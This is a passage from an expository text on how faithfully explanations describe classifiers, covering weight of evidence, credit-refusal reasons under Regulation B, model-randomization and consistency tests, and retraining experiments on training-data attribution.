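Alvarez-Melis and colleagues chose weight of evidence because it suits the way people explain things to one another. From work in philosophy and the social sciences they take the view that people explain why one thing happened *rather than* another, and do so in small steps that rule out the alternatives. Their program does something similar:

1. It divides the possible classes into two groups, one of which contains the predicted class. If the prediction is flu, the program might start with viral against bacterial diseases. Where no natural grouping exists, it looks for the split with the strongest evidence, with a penalty for uneven splits.
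2. It shows the log of the prior odds for the two groups.
3. It calculates the weight of each feature, or of each set of related features, taking account of those already counted. As with the two words, the results can depend on the order.
4. It displays the weights as bars along with their total, and may leave out small ones.
5. It discards the group without the predicted class and repeats the procedure until only that class remains. After ruling out bacterial diseases, it would compare flu with other viral ones.

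*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version and illustrates why the prior odds appear separately. A naive Bayes classifier labelled a tumour malignant because the concavity and compactness of its cells outweighed the prior odds and the cells' radius and area, which all slightly favoured benign. A single probability of malignancy would not have shown that these factors pointed in different directions.

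Naive Bayes classifiers calculate how likely each feature is under each class. For classifiers that don't, which is most of them, the program fits a separate statistical model to the inputs and the classifier's predictions, and takes the weights from that model. If the model cannot handle the dependence between features, the program uses plain weights instead. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the estimates on naive Bayes classifiers, for which the correct weights are known, and found that they improved with more data and worsened with more features. They acknowledge that the test was easy, because the estimating model made the same independence assumption as the classifier. The shared assumption also meant that the test could not reveal an error like the one with "invoice" and "payment".

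After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, ten machine-learning practitioners used the tool to answer questions about a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The random forest sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. Seven of the ten struggled with prior class probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They did better with the weights, although two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. Seven answered accurately when asked why the model had ruled out certain categories. But an answer counted as correct if, for example, it named a feature with a large positive weight in the display. The study therefore shows that practitioners can mostly read the tool's output, but it does not show whether that output accurately described the random forest.

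Two other ways to deal with prior probabilities are to balance the classes and to show users the class sizes. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) showed people weights of evidence for whether a house's price was low, medium or high, and balanced their data so that each class had 640 houses. With equal priors, the predicted class is the one with the largest total weight, so the display doesn't need prior odds. They also mention EluciDebug, an earlier prototype by Kulesza and colleagues that sorts email with a naive Bayes classifier. It shows users the important words and the size of each folder, which is an intuitive stand-in for the prior.

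### Which labels to count

So far the frequencies for the emails have come from true labels. A program can also count the classifier's predicted labels, or use its probabilities, so that an email with an 86% probability of spam counts as 0.86 of a spam email and 0.14 of another. Take the naive Bayes classifier that uses both words. It gives 86% to each of the 180 emails that contain them and 29% to each of the 820 that don't, so it labels the 180 as spam and the 820 as other. The figures for "invoice" then depend heavily on the source:

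| Source of the frequencies | "Invoice" emails that are spam | Spam with "invoice" | Other emails with "invoice" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 67% | 30% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Predicted labels | 100% | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Classifier's probabilities | 86% | 40% | 4% | 2.24 |

True labels describe the emails, while predicted labels describe the classifier's decisions. Predicted labels treat probabilities of 51% and 99% alike, so a moderately informative word can get an infinite weight. In practice, programs avoid infinite weights by capping the logarithm or adding a small amount to every count. The classifier's probabilities preserve the differences in confidence, and here they show that the classifier is overconfident. Even so, a feature can be frequent among emails the classifier labels as spam without the classifier using it.

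Dodge and colleagues count true labels, whereas Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit their estimates to predicted ones. Sudjianto and Burakov compared conditional weights estimated from true outcomes with weights estimated from a model's probabilities. They had generated the loan data themselves, so they could calculate the correct weights. Estimates from the model's probabilities had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the feature, against 0.15 to 0.21 for estimates from separate models fitted to actual defaults, partly because a probability is less noisy than a record of whether one borrower defaulted. But their goal was to measure evidence about *default*, and the probabilities were useful for this because the model was accurate. Using the overconfident spam filter's probabilities in the same way would describe the filter more accurately than using true labels, but would describe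 the emails less accurately.

### Weighing evidence about explanations

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same formula, but without feature frequencies, to evaluate LIME and SHAP. These two popular methods score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input, and SHAP is based on Shapley values. Both can give different answers when run again. In the formula, the hypothesis is that a certain set of features matters, and the evidence is how often repeated runs of the method pick out that set.

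For a hypothesis that names two features, Conti and colleagues set the prior probability at 1/4, or odds of 1/3. If 40 of 50 runs selected exactly those two features, the odds would rise to 4 and the weight would be log 12, about 2.5. The weight would be infinite if every run selected exactly those two features, and minus infinity if none did.

One experiment used a random forest's survival predictions for 50 *Titanic* passengers. The hypothesis, from historical analyses, was that sex and ticket class mattered most. With LIME, the weight was positive for every passenger and infinite for 27 of them. SHAP's results hardly vary between runs, so its weights were all infinite, positive for 23 passengers and negative for 27. Conti and colleagues conclude that a pattern that holds for passengers in general need not explain each prediction, since other features, such as age, may matter more for some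 people.

A second experiment used generated data with three informative features and seven noisy mixtures of them. When there was little noise, the features LIME chose matched the random forest's own ranking much better than they matched the three informative features. This suggests that the forest was relying on the mixtures, and shows that a feature can be useful to a classifier merely because it overlaps with another, as "payment" does with "invoice". At moderate noise levels, LIME's choices were closer to the informative features than to the forest's ranking, so they reflected the data more than the model. Narrowing the range of LIME's random variations reduced this discrepancy.

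Conti and colleagues also took each method's average result as the hypothesis, and proved that the weight then grows without limit as the variation between runs shrinks. On four data sets with 50 inputs each, SHAP reached an infinite weight for 25 to 50 inputs per data set, and LIME for 0 to 11. A high weight in this test means only that a method is consistent, so a method that always gave the same wrong answer would also get an infinite weight.

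### Choosing reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have long used averages over a population to explain individual decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the principal reasons for a refusal. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

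The commentary describes two ways of choosing the reasons when a scoring system makes the decision. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. Or it can make the same comparison with the average among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented case with a pass mark of 68 and an applicant who scored 45:

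| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 5 | 38 | 18 |
| Use of available credit | 15 | 30 | 15 | 31 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 6 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's main problem is use of credit. Compared with everyone, it is payment history.

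Both methods compare points that the scoring system awarded, so they depend on the model, unlike raw percentages of defaulters. Frequencies still affect these points. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that in a conventional scorecard, the points for a category come from multiplying its plain weight of evidence by a fitted coefficient that accounts for the other features.

Regulation B's notification requirements remain in place after a recent overhaul, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, lists three major changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but this did not affect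 the duty to give accurate reasons.

Complex models are harder to fit into this scheme because they don't award separate points for each factor. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. The method replaces the profile's values with the applicant's, one at a time, and averages each factor's effect on the score over all possible orders. In the paper's illustration, the profile is at the 75th percentile of every feature. *Navigating Disagreement* argues for a profile closer to the decision boundary, since the applicant wants to know what they would have needed to qualify.

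*Navigating Disagreement* also gives an example in which averaging over orders produces unhelpful reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Averaging assigns 2 each to credit history and use of credit, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either credit history or use of credit would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender's figure for use of credit was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

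Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation shows that the explanation depends heavily on the comparison group. They explained 400 refusals in each of five simulated data sets, comparing each refused applicant first with random applicants who had barely passed, and then with the barely passing applicants whom the model treated most like the person refused. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason in 32% of cases, while replacing the fitted model with the true probabilities of default changed it in only about 7%. In the most extreme case, an applicant with a recent serious delinquency was using 53% of the available credit. The random applicants also used 53% on average, so in that comparison the delinquency accounted for the whole shortfall and use of credit for none of it. The similar applicants had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their credit, so use of credit became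 the main reason.

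## Would the explanation change if the model were different?

Suppose again that "payment" occurs in exactly the same 180 of the 1,000 emails as "invoice", and that a company can choose between two spam filters. Filter A flags an email if it contains "invoice" and ignores every other word. Filter B does the same with "payment". Both flag the same 180 training emails and let the other 820 through.

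An email with both words arrives, and both filters flag it. A frequency explanation would be that 67% of the training emails with "invoice" were spam, as were 67% of those with "payment". These percentages come from the labels, so they are the same for both filters. Counting predicted labels instead doesn't help, because each filter flags every training email that contains either word. A search for similar texts also returns the same neighbours for both. Yet the filters work differently. If the next email contains "invoice" but not "payment", filter A flags it and filter B doesn't.

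The argument about true labels and similar texts doesn't depend on the two words overlapping perfectly. If a program computes an explanation from only the training data, the input and the predicted class, then any two classifiers that predict the same class for that input get the same explanation. The explanation is therefore no evidence about which features a classifier uses, how it combines them, or what it would predict if the input were slightly different. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as "non-trivial" only if it rules out at least one model that makes the same prediction. The percentages and the neighbours rule out no such model for someone who already has the emails.

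The training data are some evidence about a classifier trained on them, and it would be surprising if a filter trained on these emails treated "invoice" as a sign of honest mail. But the data don't determine which filter training will produce. In a logistic regression, only the sum of the weights on "invoice" and "payment" affects the scores of these 1,000 emails, so weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 fit them equally well. The data determine even less about a neural network. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that random starting values and the random grouping of cases during training can yield different models from the same data.

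Dodge and colleagues group their frequency explanation of the reoffending classifier with the list of weights, because both "describe how the model works". But the program that produces the frequency explanation only counts labels in the training data. Dodge and colleagues also trained a second classifier, on data altered to reduce racial bias, and its weight on race was −0.036 instead of 0.177. If the second classifier replaced the first while the program went on counting the original data, every defendant whose prediction stayed the same would get the same explanation. Later in the paper, Dodge and colleagues write, more accurately, that this style "does not expose the process of the algorithm". The difference matters to readers; for instance, one participant who saw the percentages complained of "improper weighing of distant vs recent past", although the percentages contain no weights.

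### Replacing the model with a random one

Many relevance metrics do use the inside of the model, and Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 metrics to see how much difference this makes. Their first test, model randomization, comes from earlier work on heatmaps for image classifiers:

1. Rank all the training cases by their relevance to a query, using the trained model.
2. Rank them again, using a copy of the model with random parameters.
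3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the metric ignores everything the model has learned, and a correlation near 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

Hanawa and colleagues regard this as a minimal requirement for faithfulness. Their other two tests concern plausibility. The identical class test requires the top-ranked case to have the class that the model predicted. Otherwise the user gets an explanation like "this is a cat because it resembles this dog", and may reject a correct prediction. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two larger ones and trained a new model to tell those apart. If cats and trucks are both in class A, the top-ranked case for a cat should still be a cat. This test uses only queries that the model classified correctly.

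They ran the tests on six data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), questions sorted by type (TREC), news articles sorted by topic (AGNews), and two tabular sets called Vehicle and Segment. For each they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, plus a second, larger network for CIFAR-10. They repeated every test ten times with 500 queries. The main results, averaged over data sets and models, are:

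| Metric | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Distance in last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine in last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
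| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The raw-input metrics have a correlation of exactly 1 because their formulas don't include the model. The other verdicts are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The cosine in the last hidden layer passed, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.24 on five of the data sets but 0.60 on Segment. The cosine over all hidden layers failed because its correlation reached 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment, although it was below 0.3 everywhere else. Correlations can be this high because a layer with random parameters scrambles its input but tends to keep similar inputs close together, so a search in a hidden layer can return much the same cases before training as after it.

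The cosine of gradients did better, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.04. But it would fail for the reoffending classifier, where the weights affect the ranking only through the predicted class. If the classifier is given random weights and its prediction for a defendant stays the same, so does the ranking of the training cases, and the correlation is 1. If the prediction flips, every score changes sign, the ranking reverses and the correlation is −1. When the two models agree on about half the defendants, the average correlation is close to zero, and the metric appears to pass. All six data sets in this test have at least four classes, so the published averages don't have this problem in exactly this form. The problem is still a good reason to compare models that make the *same* prediction.

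### Why some metrics return the wrong class

Influence functions and the dot product of gradients do badly because, unlike a cosine, they favour cases with large gradients. Suppose one training case's gradient points in the same direction as the query's, with a cosine of 1 and a length of 1, while another's has a cosine of only 0.1 but a length of 20. Ignoring the query's length, which is the same for both, their scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the nearly unrelated case ranks higher. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that cases of extreme length were rare but that these metrics selected almost nothing else, often returning the same images for queries of different classes. For influence functions, the top image had the predicted class about 10% of the time, as expected from random selection.

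Dividing out the lengths often helps. In the identical class test with the smaller CIFAR-10 network, it raised the success rate of the Fisher kernel, a close relative of influence functions, from 0.20 to 0.93. But it raised the rate for influence functions only from 0.10 to 0.12, so extreme lengths can't fully explain their low success rate on this network.

The success of the gradient cosine in the identical class test has a simple cause. For a logistic regression with any number of classes, Hanawa and colleagues show that it is a product of two cosines:

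R = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the inputs, and r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the position of the label. If the label is cat and the classifier predicts 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, then r is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). When two cases have the same label, the only negative number in r and r′ is in the same position, so cos(r, r′) cannot be negative. It can be negative when the labels differ, which moves those cases down the ranking.

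The metric has a label check built in, and the identical class test checks whether labels match. Searches in a hidden layer don't use the training labels, but they would score a perfect 1.0 on this test by construction if restricted to cases of the predicted class. The score also doesn't measure how good the classifier is. The gradient cosine scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-10 logistic regression, which was right only 35% of the time.

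The identical subclass test is more demanding, because the built-in check can't distinguish a cat from a truck if both are in class A. But with only two classes, the gradient cosine for a logistic regression again amounts to the raw-input cosine plus that check. It beat the raw-input cosine alone by 0.98 to 0.96 on MNIST, 0.39 to 0.31 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 to 0.81 on TREC, and 0.72 to 0.53 on AGNews. These gains come entirely from the labels, not the model's weights. Gradients do add something in neural networks. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, their cosine scored 0.54, compared with 0.29 for raw inputs and 0.32 for the last hidden layer.

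A news headline from the experiments illustrates that an explanation can be plausible without depending on the model. A neural network classified "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds" as world news. Influence functions returned a report about a Greek judoka's death, labelled as sport, and the last-layer cosine returned a hurricane warning, labelled as science and technology. The gradient cosine returned a much more convincing example, a Reuters poll on Bush and Kerry, labelled as world news. The raw-input cosine, which ignores the model, returned the same Reuters poll.

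### Explanations that change for the wrong reasons

A metric that fails the randomization test ignores or nearly ignores the model, but a metric can pass and still reveal nothing about the model. For example, a program could shuffle the training cases at random, using the model's parameters as the seed. Any change to the parameters would give an entirely new order, so the correlation would be close to zero and the program would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise concludes that randomization checks are necessary but not sufficient for methods that score features.

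In a companion test, one retrains the model on randomly reassigned labels and checks whether the explanations change. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, suggests extending this test from feature scores to other kinds of explanation, including examples. It would be a poor test of frequency explanations. Shuffling the labels would lower the share of "invoice" emails labelled spam from 67% to about 40%, the share of spam in the whole dataset. The explanation would pass because it is computed from the labels, even though it ignores the model.

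The two spam filters are a harder case, because even the model-dependent metrics fail to distinguish them. Each filter can be written as a logistic regression with the same constant, with weights of 3 and 0 for the two words in filter A and 0 and 3 in filter B. Every training email contains both words or neither, so both filters give it the same probability. Its gradient and H, the matrix in the formula for influence functions, are therefore also the same under both filters. If the query also contains both words or neither, gradient cosines and influence scores rank the training emails identically for the two filters. Searching by contributions doesn't distinguish the filters either. An email with both words has contributions of (3, 0) under filter A and (0, 3) under filter B, but its distance from an email with neither word is 3 under both. A user could tell which word matters from the contributions,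 but not from the retrieved emails alone.

These metrics therefore depend on the model, but not necessarily on the part that distinguishes one way of reasoning from another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves training texts with the same encoder that feeds the model's predictions. The paper makes the suitably limited claim that the similarity scores reflect the model's actual representation by construction, and explicitly does not claim that the retrieved texts influenced the output.

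A metric that fails the test can still be useful for some purposes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used models with random parameters to compute attribution scores, which estimate how much each training case matters to a model's outputs. The scores were still informative, especially those from a method called TRAK. Some of the information in such scores evidently comes from the data and the network's design rather than from training.

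### Predicting the output from the explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, keep the model fixed and compare inputs instead. Their central measure is consistency: do inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction? For an input x with prediction f(x) and explanation e(x), it is

consistency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

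where x′ is drawn at random from the population of inputs on which people will use the system. The consistency of the whole system is the average over x.

Suppose a program explains each prediction by showing the nearest training case, and ten new emails all get the same case. The classifier labels eight of them spam and two not spam. Consistency is 0.8 for each of the eight and 0.2 for each of the two, so the average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Someone who saw only the explanation and randomly guessed "spam" 80% of the time would also be right 68% of the time, on average. Someone who always guessed "spam" would be right 80% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the first strategy's error rate is always at least as high as the second's and at most twice as high.

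A second measure, sufficiency, covers every input to which an explanation *applies*, whether or not the program gave that explanation for it. If a classifier labels a landscape as savannah and the explanation is "contains a zebra", then other pictures with zebras should also get the label savannah, even if their own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". When the explanation is a similar case, it is less obvious which inputs it applies to. One option is to count every input whose nearest neighbour is the case shown, but a user can't check this without access to the other cases. Another is to count every input within a fixed distance of the case shown.

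To estimate consistency, one takes a sample of inputs and finds, for each input, the share of other inputs with the same explanation that also got the same prediction. An input counts as zero if no other input has the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on a linear model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. Explanations that showed the word with the largest weight had an estimated consistency of 0.69, and those that always showed the first word of the review had 0.37. Explanations that showed the entire review got 0 because no two reviews were the same, although their true consistency is 1.

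The consistency of case-based explanations is hard to estimate because, with a large training set, few queries share the same nearest case, and fewer share the same three or five. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation in a sample is different, no method can tell a perfectly consistent explainer from one with a consistency of 0.5. Even moderately varied explanations require a lot of data. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves that served as its own explanation, they needed 4,300 inputs to get an estimate of 0.9, when the correct value was 1.

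An explanation can also easily achieve high consistency without containing any information about the classifier's weights, because consistency measures whether one can recover the prediction from the explanation. The frequency explanation of the reoffending classifier has one set of percentages for each predicted class, so its consistency is 1. It would be 1 for any other classifier too, including one with random weights. The case-based explanation also has a consistency of 1 for defendants with exact matches in the training data, because two of them get the same matches only if they have the same profile, and then the classifier must make the same prediction for both.

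The results also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with if-then rules, was the most consistent of four methods in the first group, at 0.934. SHAP was the most consistent in the second, at 0.885. In the spam example, "contains 'invoice'" is a perfectly sufficient explanation of why filter B flags an email in the training data, even though filter B ignores that word. Suppose 200 new emails contain "invoice", but only 180 of them also contain "payment". Filter B flags only those 180, so the explanation's sufficiency falls to 90% for filter B, while it stays at 100% for filter A.

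### Choosing the comparison

The frequency explanation of the reoffending classifier thus fails the randomization test completely but has perfect consistency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines such conflicts for explanations that score or select features. It breaks a criterion into three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number.

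The paper constructs an example with four features in which three established criteria each rank a different explanation highest. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 alone by 3, feature 3 alone by 2, and feature 4 alone by 1. Each explanation gives every feature an importance value, and the "top two" features are those with the two highest values.

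| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Squared error in predicting the four drops (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature. But its top two features, 1 and 2, are worth only 1 point without the others, so it comes last by both of the remaining criteria. Feature 1 has a large effect in combination with features 3 and 4 but almost none without them. The three criteria disagree because they compare the input with different sets of other inputs. The disagreement is not a measurement error, since all three use the same model and the same input.

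*Navigating Disagreement* concludes that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which. The paper reconstructs eight criteria in its scheme and argues that they all judge explanations against the model's behaviour and differ only in details like this one. They agree partly because the scheme admits only criteria that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It leaves out tests that alter or retrain the model, such as the randomization test.

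The point about comparisons still applies to similar cases and frequencies. Hanawa and colleagues compare a trained model with a random one, which is a lenient test because the two differ in almost every respect. A stricter test would compare two trained models that give the same predictions on the data but use different features, like the two spam filters. This is the comparison that matters if the explanation is meant to tell a user which word a filter uses. A single email containing only one of the words can distinguish the filters, whereas no number of emails containing both can.

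## Did the similar cases cause the prediction?

Like most classifiers, the one for reoffending does not use its training cases after training, so a training case can cause a prediction only indirectly, by having helped to set the parameters. The exceptions are classifiers that look up stored cases whenever they predict.

The retraining effect measures this indirect influence by training the model again without certain cases. Training involves chance, so *Datamodels* (2022) defines the effect as an average over many training runs:

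effect of removing R = E[ f(x; S) − f(x; S∖R) ]

Here S is the full training set, R is the set of removed cases, f(x; S) is the output for input x after training on S, and E is the average. In *Datamodels* the output is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier gets x wrong.

A large effect shows that the model learned something from the removed cases that it would not have learned otherwise, but not what it learned. For example, the 180 training emails that contain "invoice" also contain "payment", and no other training email contains either word. Without these 180, training could produce neither filter A, which uses "invoice", nor filter B, which uses "payment". The retraining effect is therefore large for both filters and can't show which word each one uses.

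### Removing the nearest neighbours

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested whether an image's nearest neighbours have such an effect, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. To decide which layer of a neural network to search for neighbours, they first took 1,000 test images from each data set, found each one's nearest training image in various layers, and checked whether that image's label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the share of matches rose from 0.328 in the first layer to 0.756 after the network's three main blocks and 0.881 in the last layer. On MNIST, it rose from 0.962 to 0.998.

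Yadav and Chaudhuri chose the last layer because the labels of neighbours there match the network's decisions most closely. This match is not evidence that the neighbours caused those decisions, because a trained network tends to place images of the same class close together in its later layers. The nearest image will therefore usually have the predicted label whether or not it made any difference in training.

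For each of 500 test images, they then removed the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest neighbours and trained a new network from scratch. For comparison, they removed the cases ranked highest by influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effects of retraining. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

| Data set and method | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 15 removed | 20 removed |
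|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neighbours | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, influence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, neighbours | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

On CIFAR-10, a fifth of all predictions change after one neighbour is removed and the network is retrained, but removing 20 neighbours doesn't change more. If the neighbours were responsible, it should. The changes probably come from retraining itself, because training is partly random. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report the results of retraining with nothing removed, which would have shown how many labels change by chance.

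The loss figures also point to chance. Removing cases that support the right answer should raise the loss on the test image. On CIFAR-10 the average loss fell by 0.08 to 0.53, depending on the number of neighbours removed, and the loss rose for only about 30% of the images. It is hard to see why removing an image's closest neighbours would help the network with most images. More probably, the original network happened to do somewhat worse on these images than the retrained networks did.

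The comparison with influence functions is also weak because it searched so little of the training data. To save computing time, Yadav and Chaudhuri looked for influential cases among only 1,000 training images, used 100 test images instead of 500, and froze every layer but the last. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, 0.4 of the 20 most influential. The experiment therefore can't have removed many of the cases that influence functions would have picked from the full data. Yadav and Chaudhuri suspect this is why the two methods gave such similar results.

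### Redundant training cases

Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that removing a few neighbours matters little because the remaining images contain enough information. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Removing the 20 nearest neighbours of a picture of a ship leaves 4,980 ship images, and the network can learn much the same thing from many of them.

Redundancy also makes it harder to say what counts as a cause. Suppose a classifier predicts whatever happened to most past defendants with the same profile. Six of the ten defendants who share Iliana's profile reoffended, so it predicts that Iliana will too. Removing any one of the six would leave five of nine, and the predicted label would stay the same. Three would have to be removed, leaving three of seven, to reverse it. Yet the six together are the whole reason for the prediction. A case may therefore have contributed to a prediction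 even if retraining without it doesn't change the label.

One way around this is to remove larger sets and choose them more carefully. *Datamodels* trained up to 300,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and then, for each test image, fitted a linear function that predicts a network's margin from the training images it saw. This function, the datamodel, gives each training image a weight, and the sum of the weights in a set predicts the effect of removing that set. For sets of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96.

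The datamodels then guided a search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given image on average. Among 300 random test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough for about half, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for 20%. Retraining confirmed for more than 90% of the 300 images that the chosen set was large enough. Many predictions thus depend on a small part of the training data, though usually on more than 20 images. Neighbours were a poor guide to which training images mattered. Even the best of the alternative methods compared, which included distance in a representation and influence scores, needed more than 600 removals to change 20% of the predictions.

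### Neighbours as a forecast of retraining effects

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, got much better results from neighbours by changing how they searched for them. They took representations from a separate network that had learned from the images without labels, and considered only training images of the test image's own class. They then trained a small linear classifier to tell the test image apart from the rest of its class, and ranked the training images by how close they came to the test image's side of the boundary instead of by ordinary distance.

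In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, removing up to 1,280 of the top cases in this ranking for each image and retraining changed 55% of the predictions. Removing the cases ranked highest by datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks changed 31%, and doing the same with TRAK, a gradient-based method that used 20 networks, changed 28%. The gap was smaller when fewer cases were removed. With a limit of 500, the neighbour and datamodel rankings each changed 23% of the predictions, and TRAK changed 16%.

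A limit of 1,280 is generous because it allows a quarter of the images in a class to be removed. Removing a random quarter might also change a network's predictions for some borderline images, and a comparison with random images of the same class would have shown how many. But in a smaller test on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 16 of 30 predictions changed after the removal of fewer than 130 neighbours.

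The ranking by Singla and colleagues uses no information from the classifier whose predictions it is meant to explain. When they retrained a network with a different design, the same ranking did better than TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels with 50,000, whose scores both came from the original design. A list of neighbours can therefore identify cases that mattered in training without using the model. This makes sense if different networks learn similar things from similar images. However, datamodels fitted to the full 300,000 networks still did better than neighbours at finding small sets to remove, for both designs, so resemblance doesn't fully determine which cases matter.

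Representations from a network trained with labels, as the classifier was, did worse than those learned without labels. The cosine of gradients, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend, fell between the two overall but did best when the limit was below about 200 cases. So the search most faithful to the model's own representation is not necessarily the best for finding what shaped the model.

Neighbours also did about as well as other methods in an experiment with text. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language-processing neural network, to judge whether text is positive or negative and, as a separate task, whether one sentence follows from another. For 50 random test inputs per task, they removed the 50 or 500 top-ranked training cases, retrained, and recorded the change in the probability of the class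 BERT originally predicted. They also removed random cases as a baseline, which Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment lacked.

| Cases removed | Sentiment, 50 | Sentiment, 500 | Sentence pairs, 50 | Sentence pairs, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest by distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Nearest by cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
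| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Dot product of gradients | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Cosine of gradients | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

The results for random cases varied by about 0.02, so removing 50 cases often did little more than chance would. Removing 500 had a large effect whichever method chose them. Neighbours were as good as gradients for sentiment, but for sentence pairs influence functions and the dot product were clearly ahead. Neighbours are also far cheaper. Ranking the training cases for one input took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while influence functions took about five minutes if they covered BERT's top five layers. (The influence functions in the table cover only the last layer, which takes less than a hundredth of a second.)

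The rankings by similarity and by gradients were only modestly correlated, which suggests that the two methods removed partly different cases to similar effect. If so, a prediction depends on many cases, and removing any of several sets of a few hundred is enough to weaken it, so no single list contains all the cases responsible. The random baseline is flawed because random cases come from every class, whereas near neighbours tend to share one. Part of the effect may therefore come from losing 500 examples of the same class.

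### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

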